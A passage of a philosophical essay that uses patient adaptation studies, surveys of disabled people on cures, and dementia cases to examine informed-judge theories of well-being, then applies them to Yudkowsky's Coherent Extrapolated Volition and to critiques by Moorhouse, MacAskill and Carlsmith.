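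Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their experience. The patients may have relied on a theory about how a colostomy must affect a person's life, probably the same one the public held. If so, first-hand knowledge can fade once a person no longer has the condition, and an informed judge would need to keep the memory fresh.

Another possibility is that the former and current patients in the earlier study were both reporting accurately. *Happily hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 107 patients for six months after bowel operations of this kind. Those whose operation was permanent adapted, while those who could hope for a reversal did not. The former patients in the earlier study had, by definition, had reversible colostomies, so they may have spent the whole time waiting for their old lives to resume and remembered it as the bad time it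 was. The current patients could have been having a better one.

Following the same patients before and after a colostomy reversal would help decide between these explanations. If they gave life with a colostomy a high value in the month before the operation and a low value a year after it, their memory or point of view must have changed. If they already gave it a low value before the operation, they had never adapted.

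The disagreement makes it harder to settle what is good for a person by consulting one fully informed judge. Sobel doubted that a single mind could compare many lives it had known first hand. These patients had only two lives to compare, and nearly all of them had lived both, but the two groups still disagreed. Their answers seem to depend on which life they were living at the time. Suppose a woman values life with a colostomy at 0.85 while she has one and at 0.65 after the reversal. Her ideal adviser would have to choose one of these figures or justify a third, such as the average of 0.75, even though she never held that view.

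At both times she would give up part of her life for normal bowels, so that wish survives. But its strength changes, since she would give up one and a half years out of ten at one time and three and a half at the other.

### The case for each group

Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that any single measure of well-being suits every decision, and probably no single group of judges does either. Current patients are best placed to judge whether life with a condition is worth living, because they don't have to imagine or remember it. In a lecture published by OHE (2008), a health economics institute, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argues that the public's valuations of conditions such as blindness measure how much people fear them. The study of patients planning their care shows how strong such fears can be. Only 2.5 per cent of the patients called life in their present health barely livable or worse,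 but over 60 per cent said this about each of several limitations they had to imagine. Those limitations may well have been worse than anything the patients had experienced. But a person who signs an advance refusal of treatment based on such a forecast may be refusing a life they would have been glad to have.

When current patients' valuations are used, a cure appears less valuable the better those patients have adapted. If adaptation raises the value they give a condition from 0.7 to 0.95, ten years of cure gain half a QALY instead of three. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* warns that valuations shaped by adaptation could remove the justification for treating an illness. Patients who have adapted would then lose out to patients who complain. Adaptation may also involve lowering one's hopes, although some people come to regard a disability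 as part of who they are and would not describe that change as lowering their hopes.

Menzel, Dolan and colleagues observe in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* that people who only imagine being ill have not adapted to illness. Members of the public are therefore poor judges of daily life with an illness, but they are still fully aware of what an ill person can no longer do. They also pay for the health service, and most of them don't yet know which illness they will get, so they have less reason to favour one group of patients over another. The case for using the public's values is strongest when the decision is how much to spend on preventing a condition in people who are still well.

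*Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* argues for asking former patients how bad an illness is. They have had the illness, no longer need to make peace with it, and can compare it with their current health. But if Smith and colleagues are right about memory, former patients may know less about the illness than they think. Doctors also can't yet cure the conditions that frighten people most, such as paraplegia, so there are hardly any former patients to ask about them.

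## Identity: would people accept an improvement that changes who they are?

*A lot of people want kids* contains the 2025 version of the DNA offer, in which the treatment "doesn't change the person's personality or cause other harmful side effects". The word "other" implies that any change of personality would be harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares include the clause to reassure people with reasonable doubts about new technology, but it also removes one of the main reasons for refusing.

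Without the clause, a refusal would be very weak evidence that a parent cares about DNA. Suppose, in the points used earlier, that Gus puts both the DNA and the strangeness at zero, but puts a change in his daughter's character at a loss of 25. He would turn down a health gain of 20 even though he doesn't care about DNA. We would learn more from an acceptance than we would with the clause, because it would show that the parent's attachments to the DNA and to the child's character together came to less than the gain.

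The clause also assumes that the person treated already has a personality, which is true of a six-year-old but not of an embryo. The 2023 offer promised a child who was a bit more cheerful, which can only mean more cheerful than the child the parents would otherwise have had, whom they will never meet. Parents may therefore accept a change at conception that they would refuse for a daughter they know, and that adults may refuse for themselves.

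### What people mean by staying themselves

Someone who says "I want to stay who I am" could mean several things. Philosophers call a person numerically the same if they are one and the same individual as before. A woman who becomes sullen and suspicious after a head injury is numerically the same person, since she still owns her house and is still her children's mother, but her family may say she isn't herself because her character has changed. A man who has been deaf all his life and gains hearing might keep his memories, sense of humor and temper, but feel that he no longer belongs among the people he grew up with.

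Disagreements over identity are mostly about character and belonging, and an improvement can affect one without the other. Hardly anyone fears that a pill or an operation would literally replace them with someone else.

### Which traits people protect

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies on whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their own traits. They also asked how fundamental each trait was to a person's identity. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness least fundamental, and mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness most fundamental. Mathematical ability came in the lower half. People were much more reluctant to take a pill for the traits they considered fundamental, and they mentioned authenticity most often as a concern.

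If parents think about their children the way these participants thought about themselves, the "bit more cheerful" part of Yudkowsky's 2023 offer would trouble them more than the "bit smarter" part. The polls on gene editing described earlier suggest that even extra intelligence is unpopular, though people may object for reasons other than identity, such as fairness.

It seems odd to turn down extra kindness, since almost nobody thinks being kinder would be bad. Moral disapproval doesn't explain it well, because how acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. They may want their kindness to be their own doing. They may also think they are already kind enough, whereas nearly everyone would like a better memory.

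The reluctance disappeared when advertising slogans presented a drug as enabling people's fundamental self instead of enhancing it. In the study by Riis and colleagues, people who saw the "enabling" slogans were more interested in a drug for a fundamental trait than people who saw the "enhancing" ones, and they did not prefer drugs for less fundamental traits.

The refusal of the pill fails the strict standard suggested earlier, that a value must survive every fair presentation of the facts, but the wish to stay oneself might meet it. Someone who refuses a drug when told it would turn them into a more sociable person, but accepts it when a slogan says it would let their sociable side out, wants to remain who they are in both cases. The slogan has changed their belief about what the drug does. It is unclear whether the slogan is fair, because no chemical test could show that they had a sociable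 side all along.

### Would disabled people take a cure?

Some disabled people find it hard to separate better health from becoming a different person. Pulrang, writing in *Disabled People Explained*, would love to breathe more easily but can't imagine what life or personality would come with having a straight spine and being six feet tall instead of four. Pulrang adds that people who became disabled recently often feel differently because they vividly remember who they were before.

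Several surveys have asked about a hypothetical cure. *Disability Identity and Attitudes Toward Cure in a Sample of Disabled Activists* (Hahn and Belt, 2004) asked 156 members of ADAPT, an American disability rights group known for civil disobedience, how far they agreed that they would not want a cure even if they could get one by taking a magic pill. In 2022 Autistic Not Weird, a website run by an autistic former teacher, asked autistic people about a cure for themselves and parents and carers about one for their relatives. *From the lab to the people*, a review of possible treatments for Down syndrome, reports a survey by Angela Inglis and colleagues of 101 Canadian parents of people with the condition. *Preliminary perspectives on gene therapy in fragile X syndrome* asked 195 parents and carers whether they would consider gene therapy for fragile X, an inherited condition that often causes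 intellectual disability.

| Who answered | Whom the treatment was for | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled activists | Themselves | 45 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Autistic people | Themselves | Under 10 per cent | Over 80 per cent |
| Autistic parents and carers | An autistic relative | 9 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Non-autistic parents and carers | An autistic relative | 26 per cent | 52 per cent |
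| Parents, Down syndrome | Their child | 41 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Parents and carers, fragile X | The person they care for | 67 per cent would consider it | 10 per cent |

These figures show that many people would refuse, but they don't show how common refusal is among disabled people in general. People who risk arrest for disability rights are unlikely to be ashamed of their disabilities, and readers of a website that celebrates autism are unlikely to dislike being autistic. The fragile X question is also milder than the others, since a parent can consider a treatment and then decline it.

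*Autistic Self-Advocacy and the Neurodiversity Movement* explains that some parents of children with severe intellectual, language and behavioural difficulties think autistic adults without those difficulties can't speak for their children, because they don't know what the children's lives are like. Autistic Not Weird replies that its non-speaking respondents with learning difficulties gave almost the same answers about a cure as everybody else. But those respondents were able to complete a survey, which many of the children couldn't do. A few autistic people publicly disagree with the majority about a cure. Dispatches from the Autism Wars' *I Would Cure My Autism* suggests treating particular symptoms, such as sensitivity to noise or light, because by adulthood autism has shaped everything a person has learned from other people and a full cure is probably impossible. So even a writer who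 would take the cure thinks autism is bound up with the person.

Hahn and Belt examined why some activists would refuse a cure. Activists with a positive personal identity as a disabled person were more likely to refuse, as were those who became disabled before age 18. Attachment to other disabled people made no significant difference. Hahn and Belt conclude that a cure threatens people's sense of self more than it threatens their ties to a community.

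The first part of this result is less informative than it sounds, because the measure of personal identity included agreeing that "I'm glad to be a person with a disability", and someone who is glad to have a disability will be less keen to lose it. The measure of community covered things like wanting to learn the history of disabled people, but not whether people would lose their friends if they were cured. The finding about age is more useful, and it fits what Pulrang says about remembering an earlier self.

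Parents of people with Down syndrome separate the condition from the illnesses that come with it. In a survey by Rogers and colleagues, described in Behaviorist Book Club's *Down Syndrome Cures*, 427 of 429 parents would give their child a medicine to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but only 225 of 425 would give one to cure Down syndrome. Of the 35 people with Down syndrome who also answered, 33 liked who they were and 27 were glad to have Down syndrome, but 23 wanted to learn faster. People can like who they are and still want to improve an ability. Among Canadian parents surveyed, 61 per cent welcomed the idea of reversing intellectual disability, 20 points more than would have cured Down syndrome.

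Lin, who reported on the Canadian survey for the University of British Columbia, says parents' worry about how a cure would affect their child's personality was a major theme. Many parents thought a cure more acceptable before birth or soon after, when there would be less of a personality to lose. Another reason Lin gives is that the child would not grow up with people treating them differently. Michie, Allyse and Riggan surveyed 532 parents and carers and found many torn between wanting a better quality of life for the child and not wanting to erase their personality.

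Some people refuse an improvement for political reasons as much as for reasons of identity. In *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals*, respondents feared that genetic research would lead to the abortion of autistic fetuses, and that talk of a cure would increase stigma. Somebody with those fears might oppose developing a cure but still take it if it were harmless and already available.

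Attitudes toward curing autism also vary with whether people have heard of the neurodiversity movement, which regards autism as a natural human difference. In *Deficit difference or both*, an online survey of 657 people, those who had heard of the movement thought it less important for parents to seek a cure for a child's autism than those who hadn't. They also reported more positive feelings about autism but no fewer negative ones, so the movement doesn't seem to hide the difficulties from them. The survey can't show that the movement changed anyone's mind, because people who already like being autistic may seek it out.

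### Deafness and gene therapy

Many members of signing communities call themselves Deaf, with a capital letter, and regard deafness as a culture. Hahn and Belt mention deaf people who refuse cochlear implants, devices that electrically stimulate the hearing nerve, because they fear losing sign language and Deaf culture. The US National Association of the Deaf condemned the approval of implants for children in 1991, but by 2000 it accepted them as one choice among several.

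Anna Middleton and colleagues surveyed deaf people at a 1997 conference on Deaf culture in England. Of the 87 who replied, 55 per cent thought genetic testing for deafness would do more harm than good. Only 14 would consider a test during pregnancy, and four of those would have preferred a deaf child. The question was about testing, not a cure, and people who attend such a conference probably value Deaf culture more than most deaf people do.

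Gene therapy has since made the question practical for a few families. Children with two faulty copies of the gene OTOF are born deaf because their inner ears can't pass signals to the hearing nerve. In a Chinese trial published in 2024, doctors put a working copy of the gene into the ears of six such children, and five gained hearing. In a trial of a similar treatment published in 2025, the hearing of nine of twelve children improved enough to meet the trial's target. Deaf people have reacted much as they did to cochlear implants. Some welcome another choice, while others object to treating deafness as a defect and worry about the future of sign languages.

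Deaf adults and the parents who choose the therapy face different decisions. A Deaf adult who refuses it wants to keep a language, friends and a way of life. A one-year-old doesn't have these yet, and most deaf children have hearing parents, so the therapy brings the child into the parents' community. If the parents were Deaf, it would take the child out of their community.

The therapy could also change what later families want. If most deaf babies received it, there would be fewer people to sign with, and schools for deaf children would close. Deaf parents who still valued Deaf culture as much as ever might then choose hearing for their child, just as Dev accepted the DNA offer once refusing it would have hurt his child.

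### Barnes on adaptive preferences

People who think that disability makes life worse often dismiss these refusals as adaptive preferences, meaning preferences people form by adjusting to limited options. Elizabeth Barnes argues against this in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016). Circumstances shape nearly everybody's preferences. A gay man may be glad to be gay even though prejudice makes his life harder, and few people now would dismiss his gladness as an adaptation. If we believe him but not a disabled woman who says the same about her disability, we have already assumed that there is something bad about being disabled. Her testimony is supposed to help us decide whether that is true, so we can't dismiss it by assuming the answer.

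Barnes holds that a physical disability makes a person different but doesn't in itself make them worse off. She grants that it may deprive people of particular good things, and that the way others treat them may make it much worse. She limits this claim to physical disabilities, so it doesn't automatically cover autism or Down syndrome.

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reject the comparison. They argue that if disability were merely a difference, it would be hard to explain why causing it is wrong. Barnes can explain most cases. It is wrong to make a large change to someone's body without their consent, whether the change causes a disability or removes one, and adjusting to a new body is difficult and painful. This explanation is weakest for babies, who can't consent to anything and have no old life to miss, and babies are the ones parents must make gene therapy decisions for.

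A critic could also have doubts without assuming that disability is bad. Disabled people sometimes say they would give up a great deal for a cure, as many dialysis patients did in the studies described earlier. Barnes's argument gives equally good reason to believe both the 47 per cent of ADAPT activists who would refuse the magic pill and the 45 per cent who would want it, so it doesn't support a general verdict that disabled people want to stay as they are.

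Elizabeth Harman makes a different reply in a 2009 paper about decisions that people expect to be glad of. A deaf adult may reasonably be glad that their parents refused an implant, because the life they love grew out of that refusal. But if the parents had agreed to the implant, the hearing adult would probably be glad of that too. Neither person is confused, but being glad of the choice can't show that the parents should have made it. This seems right, and it applies equally to hearing people who are glad they can hear.

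### Dementia and the true self

Dementia also creates a conflict between the values a person has held for years and what they want later. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a dementia patient who seemed happy. Suppose she had earlier refused, in writing, any treatment for a life-threatening illness if she ever developed dementia, and that she now falls ill and asks for treatment.

In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) prefers less dramatic cases, because life-and-death questions bring in other moral issues. In one, Ms Bell has fairly advanced dementia and takes great joy in giving the family heirlooms to her neighbours. Keeping the heirlooms in the family used to mean a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, Ms Bell makes a joke and changes the subject.

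Rebecca Dresser would follow Ms Bell's present wishes, because she thinks nothing can be in a person's interests if they can no longer care about it. Dworkin would follow Ms Bell's former values if she had lost her sense of her life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska requires less than Dworkin, and would give Ms Bell's present view full authority because Ms Bell still cares about making others happy. Franklin-Hall asks whether Ms Bell can still understand what the heirlooms meant to her and why. If she can, she has changed her mind, as anyone may. If she can't, her old value remains her last real judgement about them, though she keeps authority over other parts of her life.

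When a patient with dementia reverses an earlier wish about treatment, most people side with the later wish, but less often when they imagine themselves as the patient. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans to imagine that they, their best friend or a stranger had developed dementia and then a second illness that was fatal but treatable. In every version, the patient now wanted the opposite of what they had wanted before. Participants said whether doctors should treat the patient, and whether the patient was still their "true self", meaning who they really are deep down.

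| Patient | Now wants treatment: would treat | Still the true self | Now refuses treatment: would not treat | Still the true self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78 per cent | 75 per cent | 64 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Best friend | 77 per cent | 70 per cent | 63 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Participant | 59 per cent | 51 per cent | 54 per cent | 53 per cent |

In most versions, people who thought that the true self was still there were more likely to follow the patient's new wish. But their judgments about the true self may partly reflect approval of how the patient was now. The patients who now wanted treatment were generally happy and those who now refused it were depressed, and participants were more likely to see the true self in the happy patients. Toomey and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to credit others' true selves with values like their own.

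The gap between how we judge changes in ourselves and in others matters for enhancement. We might think that a friend who had become cleverer, calmer and less interested in football was still the same person, but feel that we would disappear if we changed in the same way. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with an improvement instead of a decline.

### When the person before and the person after disagree

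*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts the philosopher Richard Arneson's thought experiment about a pill that replaces everything a person wants. In this version, Arneson loves his spouse Sam, his family, philosophy and mountain biking, and is very happy. After taking the pill he would want only to learn about the world, so he would leave them all and spend his days reading science. He would be happier still, and unlike someone in the experience machine, he would not be deceived about anything.

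Whether Arneson takes the pill or refuses it, his choice will produce a person who approves of that choice. If he refuses, he will be glad he refused, because he will still love Sam.

The essay argues that Arneson should refuse the pill if he prefers to. A young smoker who ignores the regrets of old age neglects feelings he will have. Arneson, by contrast, will wish to have taken the pill only if he takes it, so his refusal disappoints no one. The argument is strong, but it greatly favors whichever values come first. An eight-year-old boy who refuses to learn to read could use it too, since the adult who would have loved novels will never exist. The essay allows that children are often wrong about consequences. But prospective parents also choose without knowing what the new life will be like, and few people think they should therefore always stay as they are.

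Letting the improved person decide is no more neutral, because Rosati's worry that your informed self may not be you and Agar's body-snatchers example both give us reason to distrust that person's approval. Arneson thinks that if a friend swallowed his pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. That view avoids taking sides, but it also implies that concern for the friend would give us no reason to stop someone from slipping the pill into their drink.

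Requiring both the present person and their informed self to agree would settle easy cases like Lonnie's, where both want him to feel better. When they disagreed, nothing would change, which is the outcome the present person wanted.

Franklin-Hall's question about dementia helps with some of the harder cases. An enhanced woman could presumably still understand why she once loved her weekends in the pub, so if she gave them up for reasons she could explain to her old friends, she has revised her values rather than merely lost them. But understanding an old value can't be enough to make giving it up a revision. After the pill, Arneson could still explain why he had loved Sam, even though a chemical had ended that love without giving him a reason to stop.

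The conflict also affects how researchers should ask about identity. If they asked Arneson before and after the pill whether he wants to remain who he is, he would say yes both times, but the second time he would mean the man who reads science all day. A survey would record that the value had survived, although everything he had originally meant by it was gone. Researchers would do better to ask people beforehand which traits and attachments they mean, and then ask about those by name afterwards.

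## Using the thought experiments to extrapolate human values

Our decision about Arneson's pill affects no one, but someone who built a very powerful AI would have to decide what it should do for people whose stated wishes are partly mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should start from what people are like now, work out what they would want under idealised conditions, which he calls extrapolation, and act where those wishes agree. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such an AI.

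### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is to take A, while his volition is for B. A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him B or secretly move the diamond into A. The helper could also let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Some of these options respect Fred's choice more than others, so knowing his volition doesn't settle how to help him.

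Yudkowsky then makes the problem harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asking what code he would want one to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he might have rejected much of what his people believe. If he could go through those years several times, he would probably write different code each time. But it is much easier to work out what Fred would reject than what he would choose. Even the uneducated Fred, who doesn't know what a paperclip is, would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

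### Four conditions

| Condition | Yudkowsky's example | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| We knew more | Fred learns that the diamond is in box B | Full information |
| We thought faster | After another week's thought, you see how to get a banana with three ropes and a teddy bear instead of an elaborate contraption | Enhancement of the judge |
| We were more the people we wished we were | Fred hates Steve less and no longer wants to kill him | Enhancement of the judge, in a direction the judge chooses |
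| We had grown up farther together | Nobody develops alone in a padded cell | Social normalisation, in part |

In the third example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

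The fourth condition differs from the one Yudkowsky gave Patel. In the DNA offer, he supposed that a parent's friends were all accepting. Under CEV, the AI would extrapolate the friends too, so it would have to work out whether they would accept. If they would refuse, growing up farther together might make a parent more attached to DNA.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how unreliable an extrapolation is, though he admits they are ad hoc. Spread is high when the result is unpredictable, as when you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At a short distance you would readily agree, at a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at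 a long distance you could not understand the result.

A short distance doesn't prove that an extrapolation is accurate, because people also readily agree with explanations that flatter them. The participants who warmed to a drug when it was advertised as enabling their true selves might have said the slogan described what they had wanted all along.

CEV would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's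 life with them. He had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the paper, because requiring wide agreement could make it too hard to correct the programmers' early mistakes.

### Does the order matter?

Suppose Noor wants a child who shares her genes, and the wish is worth 10 points to her. Six points come from her belief that she would otherwise miss the special bond between parent and child, as many of the patients at the Belgian clinics believed. One point comes from hastily inferring that a child with her genes is bound to be musical. The other three come from valuing the shared genes for their own sake.

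Knowing more removes the six points, and thinking faster removes the one. The effect of growing up with others depends on how strong the wish is at the time. If the wish is worth at least 5 points, Noor seeks out people who care about family lines, and their company adds 4 points to what she feels for the genes themselves. If it is worth less, she spends her time with other people and loses 2 points. When she becomes more like the person she wishes to be, she keeps the wish if it is worth at least 5 points and otherwise gets rid of it as a nuisance.

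| Step | Facts first | Company first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| First | Knows more: 4 | Grows up with others: 14 |
| Second | Thinks faster: 3 | Becomes who she wishes to be: 14 |
| Third | Grows up with others: 1 | Thinks faster: 13 |
| Fourth | Becomes who she wishes to be: 0 | Knows more: 7 |

Noor goes through all four conditions either way, but she keeps the wish only if the facts come last. Repeating the steps would not make the two results agree, because if she has lost the wish there is nothing left to strengthen, and if she has kept it she has no false belief left to remove. The numbers are invented, but false beliefs really can sustain a wish until the person grows attached to its object for other reasons.

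A wish that began with a false belief need not be mistaken. Someone may take up the violin because they wrongly believe it will impress a neighbour, and come to love playing it. This counts against insisting that the facts come first on the grounds that a mistake would otherwise help to form the later attachment.

Yudkowsky would allow the AI to try a second order if the first produced no agreement. This would not help if everyone were like Noor, because each order would produce perfect agreement, but on opposite answers, and the AI would act on the result of whichever order it tried first. It would be better to treat the difference between the orders as a kind of spread. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where the spread is large, which here would mean letting Noor decide.

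### Three uses of such cases

People use these thought experiments to separate what someone wants from the means they ask for. This works well for Fred, because we know why he wants the box and he would agree as soon as we opened both boxes. It works less well when we have to guess the purpose, as with the man who points at a bottle and says he wants some of that. To conclude that Noor doesn't really want a genetic child, we would need to know that she wanted the genes only because she wanted the bond.

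The cases can also help to predict agreement. If two people disagree only because one of them has a fact wrong, correcting it will end the disagreement. Yudkowsky adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, whereas the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. But facts can divide people who used to agree. Two women may both insist on a genetic child because they think love depends on a genetic tie. When they learn that it doesn't, one may happily use a donor, while the other finds that she still wants a genetic child. To predict agreement, we must therefore also assume that the values people keep once they know the facts are alike.

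Overriding someone's present wishes needs much stronger premises. The extrapolation has to be accurate, the improved person's view has to have authority over the actual person, and acting on that view has to be better than explaining it and letting them choose. Yudkowsky thinks one person should not do this to another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision should stand, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to an AI, which might extrapolate far more accurately. But greater accuracy supports only the first premise. Perfectly predicting that a mother would accept the DNA offer if she were cleverer would not by itself entitle anyone to replace her child's DNA.

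### Would reflection bring agreement?

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that people would come to agree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they consider whether most people would reach the correct moral view, and be motivated by it, if they reflected with the help of advanced AI.

Most people agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence that they share the same underlying values. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both want people to be healthy. With much better technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would find close to worthless. People also have reasons to conform. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government,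 the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot can end up at most 20 metres apart if each walks 10 metres, but they could end up 200 miles apart if each walks 100 miles. This comparison assumes that they set off in unrelated directions. If facts and good arguments lead everyone towards the same views, reflection will bring together people who started far apart, as Yudkowsky hopes.

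Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, they may be so alien that people would not want to act on them, and that if there are no such facts, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same place. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that Moorhouse and MacAskill assume without argument that people would discover moral facts, if there are any, through reflection.

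Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with Yudkowsky less than it seems, because they are asking for much more agreement than he needs. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a future nearly as good as possible, while CEV can ignore the questions on which people differ. In Yudkowsky's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop paperclip-making machines from destroying them, but they may never agree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machines and leave the toppings alone. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people who think a great future must have recognisably human values and people who hope for radically different successors. Both groups want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

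People might also ignore the results of their reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would no longer put your partner's interests above a stranger's. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. Getting richer may not make people act on their ideals either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could expect about $800 billion a year in returns on their wealth, but give away about $50 billion.

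Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. If most people wanted a comfortable, familiar utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its mind. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from less than 1 per cent.

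#### Testing it on a small scale

Researchers can give people several days to think, as the organisers of the British citizens' jury on embryo editing did, but not a million years. To find out whether reflection brings agreement, they would need several juries that started with different views and never met. The juries' views should move closer together if Yudkowsky's hope is justified, and further apart if people are like the two walkers. Half of the juries should hear the evidence in the opposite order, in case the order affects people's views, as it does Noor's.

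Language models could make such experiments cheaper by answering each participant's questions and presenting the other side's case. But if everyone consulted the same model, they might come to agree because it had influenced them in the same direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to choose AI advisers with different training and personalities, which could move their views further apart. An experiment would therefore have to use several models and check whether people who had consulted different ones still came to agree.

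### Who decides what counts as ideal?

Anyone who calls a condition ideal has already judged that people's wishes are better under it. Loeb uses the term "epistemic intuition" for the idea that informed motives are better than uninformed ones. This idea is hard to doubt when someone looking for a diamond learns where it is. It gives less support to the conditions about becoming a better person and growing up together, which can change a person's aims without correcting any belief.

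*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes this point with a forager who wants to hunt well and become chief. In other circumstances the same person might have been a vegetarian mathematician. It would be odd to conclude that the forager really wants to prove theorems, and the essay argues that nobody really wants anything independently of their circumstances. A commenter replies, much as Railton would, that under CEV the improved person says what the present one should want. That doesn't help the forager much, because the mathematician might sincerely advise him to give up hunting.

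The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops the problem in an essay on the limits of idealised values. He had tended to think that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. To show how strange that version might be, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors. He can't explain its appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The actual Joe could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. It is unclear whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or his values have just become alien.

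To extrapolate a person's values, we need to know which ways of changing that person are improvements. A novel might contain no false statements and still turn most of its readers into egoists. An altruist would call the novel brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which changes to trust and finds problems with all of them.

We could look for a procedure that is correct whatever anyone thinks of it, such as giving people all the facts. But people who know all the facts must still decide how to settle conflicts among their values, such as how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition. The order in which they learn the facts may also affect the values they end up with.

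We could instead use the procedure the person favours now, but people may be as conflicted about procedures as about anything else. They can also favour bad ones, such as a procedure that would never let them question their present beliefs. This approach also gives some wishes priority over others without explaining why. Carlsmith's Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both are wishes, so we need a reason to let the second overrule the first. Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred and Steve needs the same reason. There may be such a reason, but it would be a judgement about which parts of a person ought to take priority.

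The remaining possibility is to use the procedure the person would favour once idealised. This is circular, because idealising them already requires a procedure, just as a group that can't agree on a voting system can't choose one by using the best voting system. The person's later approval also doesn't show that the procedure was good, since a successfully brainwashed person may be delighted with the brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't solve the problem, because even if ten copies of you thought about each step for a thousand years, you could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies.

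Carlsmith accepts that some of this indeterminacy may be harmless. Almost no plausible idealised version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks or torturing cats, and when almost all versions warn against something, the actual person has good reason to listen. This supports Yudkowsky's idea that the AI should be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. But it doesn't help when half of the versions would keep a wish for genetic children and half would drop it.

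Carlsmith also worries that deferring to an idealised self can be passive. Imagine a woman who wants to do whatever she would do if she had full information. Once she has it, her rule is to do whatever she would do in the situation she is already in, which doesn't help her choose. At some point she has to make up her own mind. Carlsmith had a friend who was upset that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith argues that the friend can refuse to follow that self, since imagined selves are advisers and what they would want is only one more fact to consider.

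Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 2004. He feared that people who kept consulting their volitions would one day be told that they knew no other method. So he wanted an AI that would "shut up and help", dealing with emergencies and leaving people to invent their own philosophies. Carlsmith's objection is much stronger against an AI that kept choosing people's aims for them.

### Defining what is good or estimating it

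CEV for a single person closely resembles the ideal-adviser theories that Sobel attacked. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, reply that an ideal-adviser theory defines what is good for someone, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case, while CEV only has to estimate what is good accurately enough for the AI to act well.

They suggest doing this with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in the person's life and developing in different ways. Some of these versions would then vote on choices and trade with one another. Sobel's problems with amnesia disappear because no single mind would have to live every life, forget it and then remember it. But no member would have experienced all the other lives, and if most of the possible lives would drive the person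 mad, most members chosen at random could be mad.

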